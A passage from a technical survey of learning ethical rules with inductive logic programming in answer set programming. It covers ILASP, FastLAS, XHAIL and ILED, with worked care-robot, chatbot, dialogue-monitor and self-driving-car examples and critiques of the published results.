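The two programs disagree only on the last line. Suppose a resident collapses in the dining room, an ambulance is coming, and a visitor asks the robot what was on the lunch menu. Under the second program, the robot may not answer. One more judged case of this kind would eliminate that program. *A Model-Oriented Approach for Lifting Symmetries in Answer Set Programming* (2022) notes that when several hypotheses tie, the system returns one of them. A developer who sees only the output may therefore not learn that there was another.

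The result also depends on which word the developer puts in the head. If `permitted` takes the place of `wrong`, cases 1 to 4 have a single shortest program:

```
permitted :- not private.
permitted :- danger, not help.
```

It also has five literals, and it gets case 5 right though that case wasn't among the examples. It agrees with the flat program on all eight combinations. The two vocabularies describe the same verdicts, but in this example the permissions happen to be shorter to describe than the prohibitions, which a developer wouldn't usually know in advance.

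ILASP's preference for short programs can also leave a repair incomplete. Suppose a new case shows that disclosing a private matter is not wrong when the resident has agreed to it, there is no danger and no help is coming. The shortest way to fix the flat program is to add `not consent` to its first rule, which brings the program to seven literals. Adding it to both rules would bring it to eight. ILASP therefore changes only the first rule and leaves the same gap as the forgetful programmer. To close it, the judge would have to supply another case, in which the resident has agreed and help is coming.

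If the mode declarations allowed a named exception `ex`, the nested program, `wrong :- private, not ex` with `ex :- danger, not help`, would also have six literals. Length alone therefore gives no reason to prefer a general rule with an exception to two flat rules. Law and colleagues defend the preference for short programs by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest solution is best. This preference works well for avoiding needless detail, but "simplest" here means fewest literals in a vocabulary that somebody chose. A condition that protects people in a rare situation adds as much length as one that does nothing.

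### Ranked examples and weak constraints

ILASP cannot learn weak constraints from positive and negative examples alone, because weak constraints rank answer sets without ruling any out. In *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming*, Law, Russo and Broda (2015) therefore introduced ordering examples, which rank the answer sets of one example above those of another. They tested the method on interview scheduling.

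In a later illustration by Law and colleagues, a traveller chooses between journeys. Journey *a* has a 500-metre walk through an area with a crime rating of 2, on a scale from 0 to 5, followed by a bus ride. Journey *b* has a bus ride followed by a 1,000-metre walk through an area with a rating of 5. The traveller prefers *a*. From several such choices ILASP learned three weak constraints:

```
:~ leg_mode(L, walk), leg_crime_rating(L, C), C > 3.  [1@3, L, C]
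:~ leg_mode(L, bus).                                  [1@2, L]
:~ leg_mode(L, walk), leg_distance(L, D).             [D@1, L, D]
```

The traveller's priorities, in order, are to avoid walking where the crime rating is above 3, to take few buses, and to walk a short distance. Journey *b* violates the top constraint once and journey *a* never does, so the lower priorities don't matter for this pair. The search is the same as before, except that a hypothesis has to rank the preferred journey above the other. If an example has several answer sets, a brave ordering requires the preference to hold for at least one pair, and a cautious ordering requires it for every pair.

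For the care robot, a developer would describe two outcomes of each request, disclosing and refusing, and a judge would rank them. Suppose the judge prefers refusing in case 1, prefers disclosing in case 2 and is indifferent in case 4. These weak constraints, which have the same effect as the two that repaired case 2 by hand, fit all three rankings:

```
:~ disclose, private.  [1@1]
:~ refuse, danger.     [1@2]
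```

Without the ranking for case 4, ILASP could use one fewer literal by dropping `private`, and the robot would then avoid disclosing anything unless there was danger.

A judge has to decide more to rank actions than to give verdicts on them, since a verdict of "not wrong" doesn't settle whether disclosing is better than refusing. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) also uses ILASP with ordering examples, but to describe a neural network's preferences. A learned ranking is only as good as the source of the comparisons.

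### From ILASP1 to FastLAS

ILASP is a family of algorithms, each addressing a weakness in the one before. ILASP1 listed every hypothesis of a given length that violated a negative example and excluded them one at a time. ILASP2 extracted a reason for each violation and excluded all hypotheses that failed for the same reason. ILASP2i added the list of relevant examples, which made it more than a hundred times faster than ILASP2 on some tasks with hundreds of examples. ILASP3 introduced the coverage constraints and checks whether a constraint from one example also applies to others. This check matters when some examples may be mislabelled and the learner has to weigh many similar ones together.

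ILASP3's constraints describe an example completely and can become enormous. ILASP4 uses shorter constraints that a hypothesis must satisfy to cover an example, but they don't guarantee coverage, so it may have to return to the same example several times. Law compared the versions in 2021, including two variants of ILASP4. In its Hamilton tasks, the comparison tests whether the learner can identify graphs that contain a closed route visiting every node exactly once. In its agent task, the learner must learn which moves are valid on a grid, which requires inventing an extra concept.

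| Task | ILASP2i | ILASP3 | ILASP4a | ILASP4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, 200 correct examples | 3.1 s | 64.1 s | 4.5 s | 2.6 s |
| Hamilton, 180 examples, 5% mislabelled | over 1,800 s | 63.0 s | 47.0 s | 43.6 s |
| Agent with an invented concept, 50 examples | 2.6 s | 1,092.0 s | 15.2 s | 12.0 s |

On the agent task, ILASP2i is faster than both variants of ILASP4, the newest version. Law explains that for simple tasks without errors, the coverage constraints can add more time than they save. All the versions aim to find an optimal hypothesis, and ILASP3 and ILASP4 are guaranteed to return one if it exists, given enough time.

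All of them write out the whole rule space before they start searching, which becomes a bottleneck as the number of facts grows. Three facts give 27 rules for `wrong`. Ten would give 59,049, and twenty about 3.5 billion, unless the developer limited the number of conditions in a rule. Ethical cases can easily have twenty facts that might matter.

FastLAS, from the same research group, avoids this by working from the examples. For each one it computes a small set of candidate rules, chosen so that at least one optimal hypothesis can still be assembled from the sets. On D'Asaro's small bird task, ILASP listed ten rules and FastLAS kept one. The price is a narrower range of programs:

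| What the system can learn | ILASP | FastLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with `not` | yes | yes |
| Recursive rules | yes | no |
| Choice rules | yes | no |
| Weak constraints from rankings | yes | no |
| A user-defined measure of the best program | no | yes |

In 2021 Law also listed predicate invention among the things FastLAS could not do, so it could not learn the nested program if `ex` were entirely new. However, FastLAS has a mode that learns a predicate that appears in no example, if the background knowledge connects it to one that does. D'Asaro illustrates this with a small system of norms. A background rule makes any act that isn't permitted a fault, the examples record only faults, and FastLAS recovers the rule for what is permitted.

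In the care home, the developer could write `wrong :- private, not ex` into the background knowledge so that the program has to learn only the exception. When the search is done by hand, cases 1, 2 and 3 are then enough to determine it. The exception must hold in case 2 and fail in cases 1 and 3, and the only shortest rule that does this is `ex :- danger, not help`. Writing down the uncontroversial general rule removes the ambiguity that cases 4 and 5 left, and ILASP could be set up the same way.

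In D'Asaro's tests, FastLAS 2.2.0 took about 20 seconds on a laptop to learn an access policy from 449 granted and denied requests, each with thirteen possible attributes. The policy had around 55 rules, some of which covered only a single user. Speed depends heavily on the mode declarations. In a small task about a relation between nodes of a graph, the learned rule needed only two variables. Raising the limit from two variables per rule to four increased the running time from 0.06 to 1.7 seconds, and D'Asaro stopped the run with a limit of five after two minutes.

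FastLAS lets users break ties by setting their own penalties for rules. In one of D'Asaro's examples, adding a single line changes the learned policy from "managers have access" to "people with high clearance have access", with the same log of requests. For the care robot, an extra penalty for using the condition `danger` in a rule about wrongness would select the first of the two six-literal programs. The developer would then have to state a choice that ILASP leaves to chance. FastLAS also has a `#predict` directive, which handles a new case by finding the program with the lowest total penalty for each possible answer. This is the comparison made by hand in the table of unseen cases. If the two penalties are equal, the examples don't settle the question, and a robot could refer it to a person.

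### Learning from an agent trained on several values

Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, used ILASP to describe what a simulated self-driving car had learned. The examples came from the car's behaviour instead of a person's verdicts. The car was a reinforcement learning agent, trained by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The reward combined three aims in a fixed order of priority: pedestrian safety, passenger safety (avoiding obstacles) and reaching the destination.

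The researchers recorded the situations the car met and the actions it took. They described each situation by the direction and distance of the goal, the pedestrians and the obstacles, and each action as moving slowly or fast in some direction. Each recorded step became two context-dependent examples, one that included the action taken and one that excluded the alternatives. From about 36,000 runs they obtained 4,000 examples, and ILASP searched a space of about 300 rules. It returned three, shown here with the variables renamed:

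```
move_fast(D) :- goal_pos(D,G), G > 1, ped_pos(D,P), P > 2.
move_slow(D) :- goal_pos(D,G), G < 2, ped_pos(D,P), P > 0.
move_slow(D) :- goal_pos(D,G), G > 2, not ped_pos(D,P), distance(P).
```

Under the first rule, the car moves fast towards the goal if the goal is more than one cell away and a pedestrian in the same direction is more than two cells away. Generating the rules took about 5 seconds, while training the car took 3 hours.

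Veronese and colleagues read the rules as showing that the car puts pedestrians' safety ahead of speed, but the rules are odder than that reading suggests. The only rule for moving fast requires a pedestrian to be somewhere ahead. The last rule applies as soon as one distance has no pedestrian at it, because `P` can stand for any distance, even though it looks like a rule for a clear road. In the test scenario, which has two pedestrians, there is practically always such a distance. The last rule contains the program's only `not`, which doesn't mark an exception. Veronese and colleagues leave the use of ASP's non-monotonic features to future work.

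The three rules cover about 70% of the examples, and the researchers treat the number of uncovered examples as a measure of confidence in the rules. The 70% should be compared with the score of an empty program. Such a program derives no actions, so it covers every example that only excludes actions. If the two kinds of example were equally common, as the procedure suggests, it would score 50%. The measure also reflects only how well the rules describe the car, so the rules could score perfectly even if the car drove badly.

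The researchers then let the rules drive, with a default of moving slowly when no rule applied, and tested the result in 1,000 random scenarios:

| Average per run | Original agent | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the goal | 5.325 | 4.175 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0.077 | 0.07 |
| Collisions with obstacles | 0.0 | 0.33 |

The paper concludes that the rules perform slightly better than the original agent. They reach the goal faster, but the difference in collisions with pedestrians is too small to be meaningful. Its standard error is about 0.015, twice the difference, based on the reported spread and assuming 1,000 runs for each driver. Collisions with obstacles rose from none to an average of one every three runs. (That figure may contain a misprint, because the paper gives it a standard deviation of 0.28, but whole-number counts with an average of 0.33 have a standard deviation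 of at least 0.47.) The paper attributes many of the collisions to the default move. Even so, none of the three rules mentions obstacles, although the search space was meant to cover them, so one of the car's three aims is missing from the description. This is a serious omission for someone who wants to check a machine's values by reading its rules, and the coverage figure doesn't reveal it.

Later papers apply the method more widely. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) uses ILASP on records of planning under uncertainty, and calls the number of uncovered examples crucial when chance affects the data. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) again learns a readable version of an agent's policy from its recorded actions, using only positive examples. Three of the researchers behind the driving study have continued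 to work on training agents. They joined Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues on *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), which covers how to design environments in which an agent is sure to learn behaviour that fits several moral values.

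## Learning rules from a human teacher: chatbots and care robots

Since 2019, Abeer Dyoub, Stefania Costantini, Francesca Lisi and their colleagues have built systems that learn ASP rules from a human trainer's verdicts, whereas the self-driving car's examples came from its own behaviour.

The group's 2019 paper on customer service employees used a learner called XHAIL. They then switched to ILED, which revises its rules as new cases arrive, for a chatbot in 2019 and 2020 and a dialogue monitor in 2021. In 2022 they went back to XHAIL for a care robot. They had named ILASP as their next step in 2020, but did not use it for the dialogue monitor or the care robot.

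### How XHAIL turns verdicts into rules

Dyoub and colleagues illustrate XHAIL with a customer who asks about a product and an employee who replies that it is environmentally friendly. They consider the reply unethical because it uses a sensitive slogan that is irrelevant to the request. The training set has five replies. Three use an irrelevant slogan and are unethical, while the other two are relevant, contain no slogan and are not unethical. XHAIL learns from them in three steps:

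1. **Abduction** is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. XHAIL looks for statements that would make the verdicts come out right if they were true. In this example they are simply the three verdicts of "unethical".
2. **Deduction** turns each statement into the most detailed rule available. The statement becomes the head, and the body receives every condition that the mode declarations allow and that holds in the case. These rules form the kernel set.
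3. **Induction** replaces the names of individual cases with variables and deletes as many conditions and rules as possible without getting a verdict wrong.

With shortened predicate names, all three kernel rules look the same once they have variables:

```
unethical(V) :- slogan(V), irrelevant(V).
```

In the third step, XHAIL gives each condition a switch that determines whether to keep it, then searches for the smallest set of switches that yields the right verdicts. Dyoub and colleagues report that XHAIL kept both conditions, and they call this solution minimal. It isn't minimal on the facts they print, because the replies with a slogan are exactly the irrelevant ones, so either condition alone gives the right verdict on all five replies. The experiment may have included examples that the paper leaves out.

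The longer rule is morally better, because a customer who asks about a product's environmental record should get an answer. But the five verdicts don't support it. To justify the longer rule, the trainer would have to add two examples, a relevant slogan and an irrelevant remark without a slogan, and judge both acceptable.

The kernel set keeps the search small. On the five confidentiality cases, with the same conditions that ILASP had, XHAIL would build one kernel rule for each case in which disclosure is wrong:

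```
wrong :- private, not danger, not help.
wrong :- private, danger, help.
```

Deleting conditions from these two rules gives 14 different rules, compared with 27 in ILASP's rule space. In the first kernel rule, XHAIL can delete only `not help`, and in the second it can delete either `private` or `danger`. XHAIL therefore finds the same two tied six-literal programs as ILASP.

In a second experiment, Dyoub and colleagues trained XHAIL on three kinds of case together: the slogan, the remark about a competitor's substandard materials, and an employee who gives one client's information to another without checking that the second client may have it. XHAIL learned one rule for each. The rule about clients appears in the paper as

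```
unethical(tell(V2, infoabout(V2))) :-
    not authorized(tell(V1, infoabout(V2))), client(V1), client(V2).
```

The head almost certainly contains a misprint, with `V2` in place of the first `V1`. As printed, the rule makes it unethical to tell clients about themselves whenever some other client lacks authorisation. An ASP program would apply the rule as printed, but a person who reads it can catch the mistake, which is an advantage of learning rules in this form.

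### Learning one window at a time

XHAIL builds its kernel set from all the positive examples at once, and when new cases arrive it has to relearn everything from the whole collection. Its induction step took 0.055 seconds for the slogan alone and 8.8 seconds for the three kinds of case together. Dyoub and colleagues expected this to become a problem with more data, and also wanted an agent that could follow changes in ethics.

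ILED stands for Incremental Learning of Event Definitions. Its developers designed it to learn from long sequences of data, which it receives in batches called windows. In the chatbot papers each window contains one judged case. ILED keeps a running hypothesis and, for each rule in it, a support set. The support set contains the detailed kernel rules from earlier cases that the shorter rule now stands for. When a new window arrives, there are three possibilities:

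- If the running hypothesis gives the right verdict, ILED leaves it alone. If the verdict is "unethical", it adds the case's kernel rule to the support set.
- If an unethical case is not covered, ILED builds a kernel rule for it and derives a new general rule from that.
- If a rule covers a case that is not unethical, ILED narrows the rule with conditions from its support set. This way the narrower rule still covers the older cases. If one rule can't do that, ILED can split it into several.

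Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2020), in *Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents*, used ILED to teach a chatbot about health claims. If the chatbot recommends a product as a healthy way to lose weight and has no verified scientific certificate for the claim, the answer is unethical. The paper traces five windows, shown here with shorter predicate names:

| Window | Makes a claim | Has a certificate | Verdict | Body of the rule for `unethical(V)` afterwards |
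|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | unethical | `answer(V)` |
| 2 | yes | no | unethical | unchanged |
| 3 | no | yes | not unethical | `answer(V), no_certificate(V)` |
| 4 | yes | yes | not unethical | unchanged |
| 5 | no | no | not unethical | `answer(V), no_certificate(V), claim(V)` |

After the first window, the rule makes every answer unethical, including "good morning". It is the shortest rule that covers the only case ILED has seen. The rule also covers the second case, and ILED adds that case's kernel rule to the support set alongside the first. Both kernel rules have the same conditions: an answer, a claim and no certificate.

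Window 3 is the first to contradict the rule, so ILED has to narrow it. It can add either `claim` or `no_certificate` from the support set, since neither holds for the new answer, and it adds `no_certificate`. Window 4 fits the narrower rule, but window 5 contradicts it, so ILED adds the remaining condition, `claim`. If ILED had chosen `claim` in window 3, it would have had to add `no_certificate` in window 4, and the final rule would have been the same.

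The final rule classifies all five cases correctly. However, the two features have only four combinations, and the trainer supplied all of them, so none is left to test the rule on. The example shows ILED revising a rule, but it can't show whether ILED generalises well.

The rule also owes its exception to the developers. The learned text contains no negation as failure, because `no_certificate` is an ordinary predicate. Its meaning comes from a rule in the background knowledge:

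```
no_certificate(X) :- claim(X), not certificate(X).
```

Together, the two rules are non-monotonic. If somebody adds a certificate for a claim, the program withdraws the verdict of "unethical". ILED learned that certificates matter, but a person had already specified that a missing certificate counts as no certificate. But the trainer also recorded `no_certificate` directly as a fact in windows 1, 2 and 5. A certificate added later wouldn't withdraw the verdicts in windows 1 and 2, because the recorded fact would remain.

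In window 5 this fact even causes the revision. The background rule applies only to answers that make a claim, and this answer makes none, so the rule would not have derived `no_certificate`. If the trainer had relied on the background rule, the rule from window 3 would already have produced the right verdict.

If ILED received the confidentiality cases in order, with predicates for the absence of danger and help, it could produce the same sequence of programs as ILASP did in the earlier hand calculation. ILASP restarts its search after each failure, whereas ILED edits its existing program. Editing saves work, but the order of the cases can then affect the result.

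Dyoub and colleagues argue that a system of this kind is transparent by design, because the answer set contains both the verdict and the facts behind it. Their interface tells the user that an answer is unethical because it makes a health claim and there is no verified certificate for it. To make the missing certificate visible, they add a rule that turns an absence into a statement:

```
-certificate(A) :- answer(A), not certificate(A).
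```

The answer set then contains `-certificate` for that answer, and the interface can display it. This partly solves the problem that `not danger(X)` leaves no trace in the answer set, although a developer has to write such a rule for every absence that an explanation might mention. The explanation for an acceptable answer is less informative, because the same program classifies any answer as ethical if it can't derive that the answer is unethical, and so the only reason it can give is that no rule applied.

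### Checking the 2019 chatbot table

In their earlier chatbot paper, Dyoub and colleagues work through six windows about sales messages. They wanted the chatbot to learn that it is unethical to make claims without supporting evidence, to manipulate customers by evoking fear or sadness, or to spread the false belief that only one product can save them. One unethical message tells customers they will become fat without the product.

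ILED starts again with `unethical(V) :- answer(V)`. In window 2 it narrows this to answers with no evidence:

```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), no_evidence(V).
```

According to the table, this rule stays unchanged in window 3, and in window 4 ILED adds another:

```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), false_belief(V).
```

The problem first appears in window 3, where the facts include emotions and a false belief but nothing about evidence. The rule can cover this case only if the program assumes that an answer with no recorded evidence has none. The next table compares the trainer's verdicts with the rules' results, with and without this assumption. For each window, it uses the rules that the paper gives after that window has been processed, and for window 6 it uses the two rules from window 4.

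| Window | Recorded facts about the answer | Trainer's verdict | Only recorded facts count | Evidence is absent by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no evidence | unethical | agrees | agrees |
| 2 | evidence | not unethical | agrees | agrees |
| 3 | exploits emotions, spreads a false belief | unethical | disagrees | agrees |
| 4 | exploits emotions, spreads no false belief | not unethical | agrees | disagrees |
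| 5 | does neither | not unethical | agrees | disagrees |
| 6 | exploits emotions, spreads a false belief | unethical | agrees | agrees |

The default assumption would explain why the table shows no revision in window 3 and one in window 4. The old rule would cover the answers in both windows, but only the one in window 3 is unethical, so ILED would have to use the support set to split the rule. But the split in the table doesn't solve the problem, because one of its two rules is identical to the old one and still classifies the answer in window 4 as unethical.

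No other program could fit the cases under this assumption. The mode declarations allow only three conditions: missing evidence, a false belief and exploited emotions. In windows 1 and 5, only the first would hold. The two answers would then have the same description but opposite verdicts, and ILED cannot learn from inconsistent examples.

If only recorded facts count, the two final rules give the right verdict in all six windows, but the sequence of revisions is wrong. ILED should have added a rule in window 3, where the old rule fails to cover an unethical answer, and changed nothing in window 4. The kernel rule printed for window 3 supports this reading. A kernel rule includes every allowed condition that holds, and this one doesn't include missing evidence.

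The trainer may also have forgotten to record evidence for the answers in windows 4 and 5. With those facts added, the default assumption gives the right verdicts everywhere, but then the rule from window 2 is sufficient and ILED has no need for the one about false beliefs. None of these readings reproduces the whole table. It is probably a hand-made illustration with a slip in it, and not the record of a run. (The spelling of the predicate for missing evidence also differs between the table and the mode declarations, and a program would treat the two spellings as unrelated predicates.)

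The table is the paper's only detailed evidence of learning, and its error concerns when a contrary case requires a new rule, which is exactly what the method is supposed to get right. The error doesn't show that ILED is faulty, however.

Under the verdict in window 4, an answer that exploits emotions is acceptable if it spreads no false belief. If "exploits emotions" means manipulating people through fear, the verdict contradicts the norm that the chatbot was supposed to learn. If it only means appealing to emotions, the verdict is reasonable, but then the chatbot has no rule against manipulating people with true statements.

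### A care robot and its ethical teacher

In *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022) next describe a robot called Hal that helps the residents of a care home, many of whom are diabetic. When Hal gets an unfamiliar request, it asks its ethical teacher, Robin, who helps it record the relevant facts and supplies the verdicts. XHAIL then learns a rule from these facts and verdicts.

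The first request comes from Carla, who asks Hal to take some insulin for her from Dave. Robin asks whether Hal knows if Dave is diabetic, because taking the insulin could then harm him. The training data consist of six verdicts on people who have insulin:

| Person | Time | On record as not diabetic | Taking the insulin is |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | no | unethical |
| p1 | 5 | yes | not unethical |
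| p2 | 2 | yes | not unethical |
| p2 | 7 | no | unethical |
| p4 | 3 | yes | not unethical |
| p5 | 4 | no | unethical |

Abduction produces the three statements that taking the insulin is unethical. Deduction gives each of them a kernel rule with the same body, which says that this is a person, that this is a time, and that the program can't show the person to be non-diabetic at that time. Induction finds that one general rule is enough:

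```
unethical(take_insulin, P, T) :-
    person(P), time(T), not not_diabetic(P, T).
```

The first `not` is negation as failure, and `not_diabetic` is an ordinary predicate. Under this rule, taking somebody's insulin is unethical unless Hal has a record that the person is not diabetic, so Hal leaves the insulin alone when it has no such record.

This rule passes the first of the two checks for exceptions, because adding the fact `not_diabetic(dave, 3)` stops it from applying to Dave at time 3. The learner itself put the `not` into the rule, which ILED did not do in the product-claims example. The rule fails the second check because it has no general place for further exceptions. If Dave isn't recorded as non-diabetic but has a large spare supply and wants to share it, somebody would have to edit the rule.

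XHAIL had little to learn, though. The mode declarations allowed only one medical fact, diabetes, and the kernel rules contain a single condition apart from the person and the time. XHAIL only had to determine whether to keep that condition. It received all six verdicts at once, so no contrary case could correct an earlier rule. The case adapts a moral dilemma about diabetics by the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, but the recorded facts don't include how urgently Carla needs the insulin.

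The second request comes during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Dave wants help to leave his room and go to the bar for a coffee. Robin asks whether he has tested positive. There are again six verdicts:

| Person | Time | Positive test on record | Goes out | Going out is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | no | yes | not unethical |
| p1 | 2 | yes | yes | unethical |
| p1 | 3 | no | yes | not unethical |
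| p2 | 4 | no | yes | not unethical |
| p2 | 5 | yes | no | not unethical |
| p2 | 6 | yes | yes | unethical |

From these XHAIL learned

```
unethical(go_out, P, T) :-
    positive(P, T), go_out(P, T), person(P), time(T).
```

Both main conditions are necessary. Without `positive`, the rule would cover p1 at time 1, and without `go_out` it would cover p2 at time 5. The rule contains no `not`, so it has no exceptions.

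Dyoub and colleagues then describe how Hal would use the rule. Another resident, Sara, asks for help going down to the gym. Hal tested her two days earlier and she was positive without symptoms, so it refuses and explains why. But the learned rule doesn't support this refusal, because it requires a positive result at the time of going out, and the background knowledge has no rule that an earlier positive result still holds.

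A developer could add a rule that does:

```
positive(P, T+1) :- positive(P, T), not negative(P, T+1), time(T+1).
```

A person who has tested positive then remains positive until a negative test. With this rule, Hal would refuse Sara's request if nobody had recorded a negative test in the meantime. But the rule would also make p1 positive at time 3, one step after the positive test, because no negative test is on record. Robin judged that going out at time 3 was not unethical. Times 2 and 3 would therefore have the same description but opposite verdicts, and no rule that the mode declarations allow could distinguish them.

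The paper doesn't specify the length of a time step. If a step is a month, p1 may well have recovered by time 3, and Sara's test is from the current step, so both verdicts make sense. If a step is a day, Robin's verdict looks like a mistake. Either way, Hal can't learn from the six cases how long a positive test should matter, which is the main thing it needs to deal with Sara.

The insulin data have the same peculiarity. Person p2 is recorded as non-diabetic at time 2, but at time 7 Hal has no such record, and taking the insulin is unethical. Hal would have to ask each time whether the same person is diabetic.

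### A monitor for customer service dialogues

In these examples somebody had already turned the situation into facts. Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues (2021), in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, built a prototype that also handles the steps before and after learning. It monitors a customer service chat in which the replies come from a person or a chatbot, and it divides the work among six software agents:

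1. The client agent passes on the customer's question.
2. The chatting agent sends the reply.
3. The text extractor copies the reply from the chat window.
4. The translator turns the text into ASP facts.
5. The ethical evaluation agent runs an ASP solver, Clingo, on the facts and the current rules.
6. The monitoring agent alerts the chatting agent if the reply is unethical.

In the paper's scenario, a customer asks about a product's features and the system answers that the product is environmentally friendly. The translator turns this answer into `environmentally_friendly(productX)`. The knowledge base lists this as a sensitive slogan and contains no information that it is relevant, so the rule about irrelevant slogans classifies the answer as unethical. If someone adds the fact that the slogan is relevant, the rule no longer classifies it as unethical.

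This is a real default with an exception, but the scenario depends heavily on the translator. In *Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues with a MAS* (multi-agent system), Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues describe the translator as a simple parser that handles a small range of English sentences and a small customer-service vocabulary. The rules apply only to what the parser extracts from a reply, so they would probably miss, for example, one that disparages a competitor through irony.

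When the solver returns no verdict, the evaluation agent opens a window for a human expert. The expert labels the case as ethical or unethical and supplies the information that ILED needs to learn a rule. The agent adds the rule to its knowledge base and evaluates the case again.

Whether the monitor asks the expert depends on how it treats answers that no rule covers. In the product-claims program of 2020, any answer counted as ethical unless a rule made it unethical. With this default, the monitor would reach a verdict on every answer and never ask for help. Without it, the monitor would need rules about what is ethical to avoid sending harmless answers to the expert too. But the learned rules shown in the group's papers are all about what is unethical, so a developer has to choose between a monitor that approves any answer its rules don't cover and one that asks about nearly every answer.

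The agent opens the expert's window when the solver returns no verdict, but not when it returns a wrong one, such as condemning an acceptable reply. ILED was built to handle cases that contradict the learned rules, but in the monitor such a case reaches ILED only if somebody notices the mistake and submits the case.

Storing learned rules can make them harder to correct. Dyoub and colleagues say one advantage of ILP is that a system can keep what it has learned as background knowledge and build on it later. This works well for new kinds of cases. But if the monitor treats an old rule as fixed background, ILED can no longer narrow it, and further rules with the head `unethical(V)` can only add verdicts. Correcting the old rule would require either keeping it in the running hypothesis with its support set or giving it a named exception from the start.

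The prototype checks a reply after the customer has received it. Dyoub and colleagues suggest that the same component could instead act as a governor, which would judge a reply before the customer sees it and block it or enforce an alternative. A false alarm now sends the employee an unnecessary message, but in a governor it would keep a legitimate answer from the customer.

They also discuss how to show that such a system behaves well. They argue that once somebody has defined the specifications of moral customer service, a person or a theorem prover could prove that the system follows them. They acknowledge that defining the specifications is the difficult part, and that whether the learned rules are complete remains an open question. A proof would also not rule out mistakes by the parser unless the specifications covered the translation from English.

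### How many cases, and whose verdicts

The four papers with detailed training data print 28 judged cases between them:

| Application | Learner | Training cases printed | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service employees, 2019 | XHAIL | 5 | a user |
| Chatbot's sales messages, 2019 | ILED | 6 | a trainer |
| Chatbot's health claims, 2020 | ILED | 5 | competent ethical judges of the domain |
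| Dialogue monitor, 2021 | ILED | none | a human expert |
| Care robot, 2022 | XHAIL | 12 | Robin, a character in the example |

None of these papers reports accuracy on cases kept out of training, and none reports a trial with real customers or care home residents. During the chatbot's training, one person types the requests and responses and adds the verdicts, although Dyoub and colleagues describe the chatbot as learning from interactions with clients. They don't name the judges, say how many there were, or say whether two judges ever assessed the same case. They report testing the monitor on "a very small set of examples".

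The researchers acknowledge the shortage of data and attribute it to the youth of the field and the privacy of ethically sensitive material. For the monitor project they published a web application where people could contribute unethical scenarios, and the care robot paper lists a large collection of scenarios for training and evaluation as future work. The small number of examples is consistent with the argument that ILP can learn from few examples, but can't confirm it. Most of the printed examples also give the learner two or three conditions that somebody had already identified as relevant. With a longer list of possible conditions, many more rules would fit the 28 cases equally well.

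Two later papers consider more broadly how AI systems could learn ethics from experience. *Learning Domain Ethical Principles from Interactions with Users* (Lisi, 2022) draws on practical philosophy to argue that AI systems could develop ethical judgment this way, and combines ASP with ILP in a dialogue system for that purpose. *Towards practical ethics for AI* (Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues, 2026) reviews about two decades of machine ethics and proposes a modular framework for deriving practical ethical rules from experience. It suggests that moral norms could emerge from reasoning about particular situations in different domains and evolve over time, and illustrates the framework's potential with a couple of medical case studies.

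They start from the claim that if there were clear rules to follow, AI would have shown long ago how to avoid unethical practices. That seems too strong, because the 2019 chatbot had one clear rule from the beginning, that giving customers incorrect information is unethical. A chatbot can still break this rule if it can't distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones, and more verdicts from a teacher wouldn't necessarily enable it to do so.

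## Which facts the rules can mention, and what they assume when a fact is missing

The chatbot can apply its rule against incorrect answers only if the program has a fact that marks an answer as correct. Likewise, a learner can write exceptions using only the predicates in its mode declarations, so someone has to think of a predicate before the learner can use it in an exception.

Suppose the care robot's developer forgets to declare `danger`. For the five confidentiality cases, ILASP can then use only these facts:

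| Case | Usable facts | Disclosing is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | private | wrong |
| 2 | private | not wrong |
| 3 | private, help coming | wrong |
| 4 | none | not wrong |
| 5 | help coming | not wrong |

Cases 1 and 2 now have the same description and opposite verdicts, so no rule can separate them. Inventing a new predicate doesn't help, because its definition would have to use the same two facts. If each unexplained example carries a penalty of 10, the optimal program is `wrong :- private`, which leaves case 2 unexplained, and the robot keeps an overdose secret. If the developer raises the penalty for case 2 to 12 because a life is at stake, the optimal program becomes `wrong :- private, help`, and the robot discloses every private matter unless an ambulance is on its way.

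If the case records already mention the danger, the developer can fix this by adding one line to the mode declarations. Otherwise somebody has to compare cases 1 and 2, because the contradiction doesn't show which fact is missing. There is no contradiction to notice until somebody has judged an emergency.

In the published systems, a person supplies the predicate. Robin asks about diabetes before Hal has any verdicts to learn from. For the chatbot's health claims, Dyoub and colleagues recommend starting the analysis of a case by asking which facts are relevant. At least one of these is the "questioned fact" that raises the ethical issue, such as the claim that a product is a healthy way to lose weight. Their mode declarations list claims, certificates and the absence of each, so ILED only has to learn which combination is unethical.

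### Predicates that already contain a judgment

A clerk could check whether a product has a verified certificate, but it is harder to check whether an answer "exploits emotions", which the trainer of the 2019 chatbot recorded as a fact. A message that customers will become fat without a product appeals to a fear. Saying that it *exploits* the fear means that it uses the fear unfairly, so anyone who records this as a fact has already largely judged the message unethical. Philosophers call such terms thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate. "Cruel" and "courageous" are standard examples.

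A rule with a thick predicate is short and looks objective, but the annotator has already made the difficult judgment. Two annotators who disagree about an advertisement would record different facts about it, and the learned rule would not show their disagreement. Neutral predicates, such as "mentions body weight" or "mentions illness", would reveal it, but the learner would then need many more cases to distinguish a manipulative advertisement from a doctor's warning. The confidentiality example has the same problem, because someone has to decide how likely and how serious a threat must be to count as `danger`.

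### From a sentence to facts

When the chatbot's trainer types a dialogue, the first step is to convert the sentences into ASP. A claim that product X is a healthy way to lose weight becomes

```
claim(productXisHealthyWayToLooseWeight).
```

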